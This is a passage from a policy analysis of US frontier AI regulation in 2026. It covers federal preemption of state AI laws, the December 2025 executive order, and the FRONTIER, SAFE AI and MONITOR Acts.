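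On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a more ambitious suit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The plaintiffs in this suit want a court to act before a disaster instead of awarding damages afterwards, which would avoid the problem of a company too small to pay. But California's main law on unfair competition requires private plaintiffs to show they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organization can sometimes meet this test by spending staff time to counter a harmful practice. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that developing the models is unlawful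 or unfair.

The executives' warnings help show that the companies know about the danger, but they are less useful for showing that a particular model is likely to cause it. If the judge agreed to stop development, he or she would also have to decide which models to cover, how long the ban should last and what evidence would end it. Legislators and regulators answer those questions when they write a rule, usually with more technical help and public comment than one court can get.

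### How much should be binding?

Liability works best for harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. The case for binding rules before release is stronger when a harm could be very large and a victim could not easily identify its source. Limiting these rules to developers of frontier models would avoid most of Thierer's objection about small companies, since few of them can afford to train such models.

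The September accord is an obvious starting point for a law, because its signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The law could require the same controls and audits of Microsoft, Amazon and any other frontier developer, and let an official punish a company that misled its auditor. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further and calls for certified independent auditors and serious civil and criminal penalties.

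Thierer's point about uncertainty still applies to the details of a law. A law that listed exact tests could be out of date within a year, whereas a duty to publish safety plans, report serious failures and submit to an audit would last longer. Duball reports that Johnson said the House AI task force's December 2024 proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in technology. Johnson also called consensus "elusive", and Trump continues to oppose new federal legislation.

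## Should federal law replace state AI laws?

Congress could replace state AI laws with a national rule but had not done so by early December 2026, and President Trump cannot do it by executive order. A single rule makes most sense for frontier models, because developers offer the same model in every state. Even for these models, the case is weak unless the federal rule is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. Congress has moved toward that view. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have blocked many state laws for three years, while the leading bills on frontier models at the end of the year would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

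### What states have done

States can regulate businesses unless federal law stops them. The Act put no duties on AI developers and did not stop states from doing so. Three laws that took effect on January 1, 2026, show how widely the states' rules vary:

- **California's SB 53** covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as the core requirement. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.
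- **California's AB 2013** requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It has no size threshold, so a two-person start-up has the same duty as Google.
- **An Illinois employment law** requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. It also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, which matters more now that federal agencies give disparate-impact cases low priority.

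New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, compares them with California's and finds that all three deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

### Floors, ceilings and executive orders

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one.

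A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A ceiling stops states from going further. Once NHTSA has a standard for some aspect of a car's brakes, a state can enforce only an identical standard for that aspect.

Suppose Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and California gave them three. If the federal rule were a floor, developers would have to meet California's deadline too. If it were a ceiling, California's deadline would have no effect.

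An executive order cannot displace a state law, because it only instructs federal officials. Displacement requires a statute or an agency rule authorized by one. A President who dislikes a state law can challenge it in court, attach conditions to federal money where Congress allows that, or ask Congress for a new law.

### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1. The proposal included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws, so legislators who disliked the patchwork of state rules would have had to accept almost no rules instead. Another attempt, through that year's defense bill, failed in December.

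On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law, but Congress has passed few AI rules for a state law to conflict with. It can also argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. State laws that force companies to publish information may be more vulnerable, because they raise First Amendment questions.

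The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allows. That limit matters because Congress created the program to expand internet access and did not tie it to state AI policy. It is unclear whether any court has struck down a state AI law at the task force's request, or whether the department has withheld money from a state because of one.

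The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois passed its frontier AI bill despite the threat, shortly before the June draft came out.

In the order, Trump asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws. The proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI, along with most state rules on data centers. In March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, asking Congress for one national standard and opposing a new federal AI regulator. The main bills in Congress since then would create such a regulator.

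### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also sponsors the CAISI and NAIRR bills, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and displace AB 2013. The draft would have preserved state laws on how people use AI, probably including Illinois's employment law.

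The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The sponsors reworked the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), limits preemption to disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. On a literal reading, California could still require developers to run a particular safety test, but it could not make them publish the result or hire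 an outsider to check it.

The July bill was narrower than the June draft, but its preemption had no end date. It was also unclear whether the bill covered existing laws. It barred states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new. But the sponsors evidently wanted to displace those duties, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names all three states' frontier laws as targets.

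Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it no longer preempts stronger state laws, and that neither do two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by early December.

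| Bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcers | Penalties or powers | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents; hire auditors and a licensed verifier | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day | No state laws on developing models for three years |
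| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | All report on new models and incidents; large ones add a safety plan and yearly audit; the largest add a licensed verifier | A new Commerce under secretary; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | No new state duties on three subjects, with no end date |
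| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Developers of advanced AI | Evaluations of models | A new regulator in Commerce | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of advanced AI | Evaluations of models | A new regulator in Commerce | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws stand |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced AI | Government approval before release | A new regulator in Commerce | Government can refuse a license | Stronger state laws stand |

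Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI.

### How the July bill would work

The July FRONTIER Act would give the government a power it now lacks, to stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it in a regulated field. Suppose a developer has revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It must hire a verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed. If the verifier finds that the developer's new model poses an imminent risk of attacks on hospitals across a region, the process would be:

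1. The verifier tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend the model for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it only after a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in court.

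The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so an attack on one hospital might not qualify.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill as flexible because licensed verifiers can change their methods without waiting for Congress. But officials could raise the computing threshold, not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

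The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless. That could attract more verifiers to the market, but their main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing their license. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

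Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This would protect developers from improvised restrictions, but the federal government would have no other way to restrict a model in such an emergency if the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can fire, refused to act.

### The case for one national rule

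A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a safety plan, people in Ohio get a model built under that plan even though they couldn't vote for the legislators who wrote the law. Under a national law, people in both states could vote for the legislators who write it.

Companies also complain about cost. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. In 2022 the think tank ITIF projected that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That projection concerns privacy and assumes every state passes its own law, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three frontier laws.

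The cost of complying with several state AI laws depends on how they differ. New York's frontier law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. A developer that prepares every report within 72 hours can meet both deadlines, although it may still have to fill in two forms. The burden is much greater when one state requires something that another forbids, or when each state requires its own audit. The frontier laws are fairly similar, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that can easily afford lawyers. The complaint about compliance costs is stronger against California's AB 2013, which a start-up must follow from its first product.

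### The case for letting states experiment

States can try different rules and show Congress which ones are practical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. California's governor vetoed one of the stricter bills in 2024. This suggests that states have been more cautious than supporters of preemption fear. Federal legislators have also learned from the states, since the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and requires a similar published plan.

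States can also act when the federal government doesn't. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, said in a statement on the June draft that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, Roll Call reported. In September 2026, ARI and groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI 2026).

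Joint enforcement is a partial compromise. Under the July bill, a state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules even if the Justice Department had done nothing. This is useful because federal enforcement can change with each President, as the Rytr case showed. But if the Justice Department sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, even if the department pursued its own case half-heartedly.

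A uniform rule makes the most sense for technical matters such as the format of incident reports, where states gain little from being different. A ceiling on the substance of safety rules is harder to defend while the dangers are changing. If a new danger appeared in 2029 and California wanted developers to hire outside testers for it, the July bill would stop California until Congress amended the law, which could take years. Under a floor, California could act at once, and developers would pay for an extra test. An expiry date like the one in the June draft would reduce the risk of a ceiling, because Congress would have to decide again whether the federal rule was good enough.

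### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They plan many AI bills for January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Congress is now much more likely to vote on frontier AI rules and much less likely to pass a law that only blocks state rules.

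Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The election is weak evidence that voters backed guardrails. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures, though he too thinks strong legislation is now much more likely.

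Winning control does not give Democrats enough votes to legislate alone. The day after the election, Hashim estimated that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans unless they changed the rules. Trump could also veto whatever passed, though it is hard to predict whether he would. He opposed new federal legislation at the time of the September accord. But his task force has since set a deadline for developers to hire outside auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize his administration's current approach. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

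Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Republicans also want. Congress enacted the 2020 Act this way, as part of a defense bill that passed over Trump's veto. But new duties for the country's most valuable companies would be controversial, unlike the AI provisions in that bill.

Preemption could also return as part of a bargain. The main gain for developers and many Republicans in the earlier bills was a single national rule. The latest versions drop it, which pleases safety groups but gives Republicans less reason to supply the missing votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive the midterms, although a federal standard could still follow.

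Like the CAISI bill, the pending frontier bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed the FRONTIER Act no further along than a committee referral in August.

### Would any bill renew the Act?

A new frontier law could leave the 2020 Act almost untouched. The July FRONTIER Act uses the 2020 Act's definition of AI, but none of its nine sections extends the Initiative or restores the research authorizations that ended with fiscal 2025. The June draft overlapped more with the 2020 Act, with one title on the workforce and another on research and international cooperation. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. It is unclear whether the draft would have amended the 2020 Act's research provisions.

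The CAISI bill would amend the Act, but like the NAIRR bill, it would add to the federal AI program without renewing all of it. The Initiative does not end until January 1, 2031, so the new Congress faces no immediate deadline. Congress could pass new yearly authorizations for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department in a separate science bill without first settling the argument over state laws.
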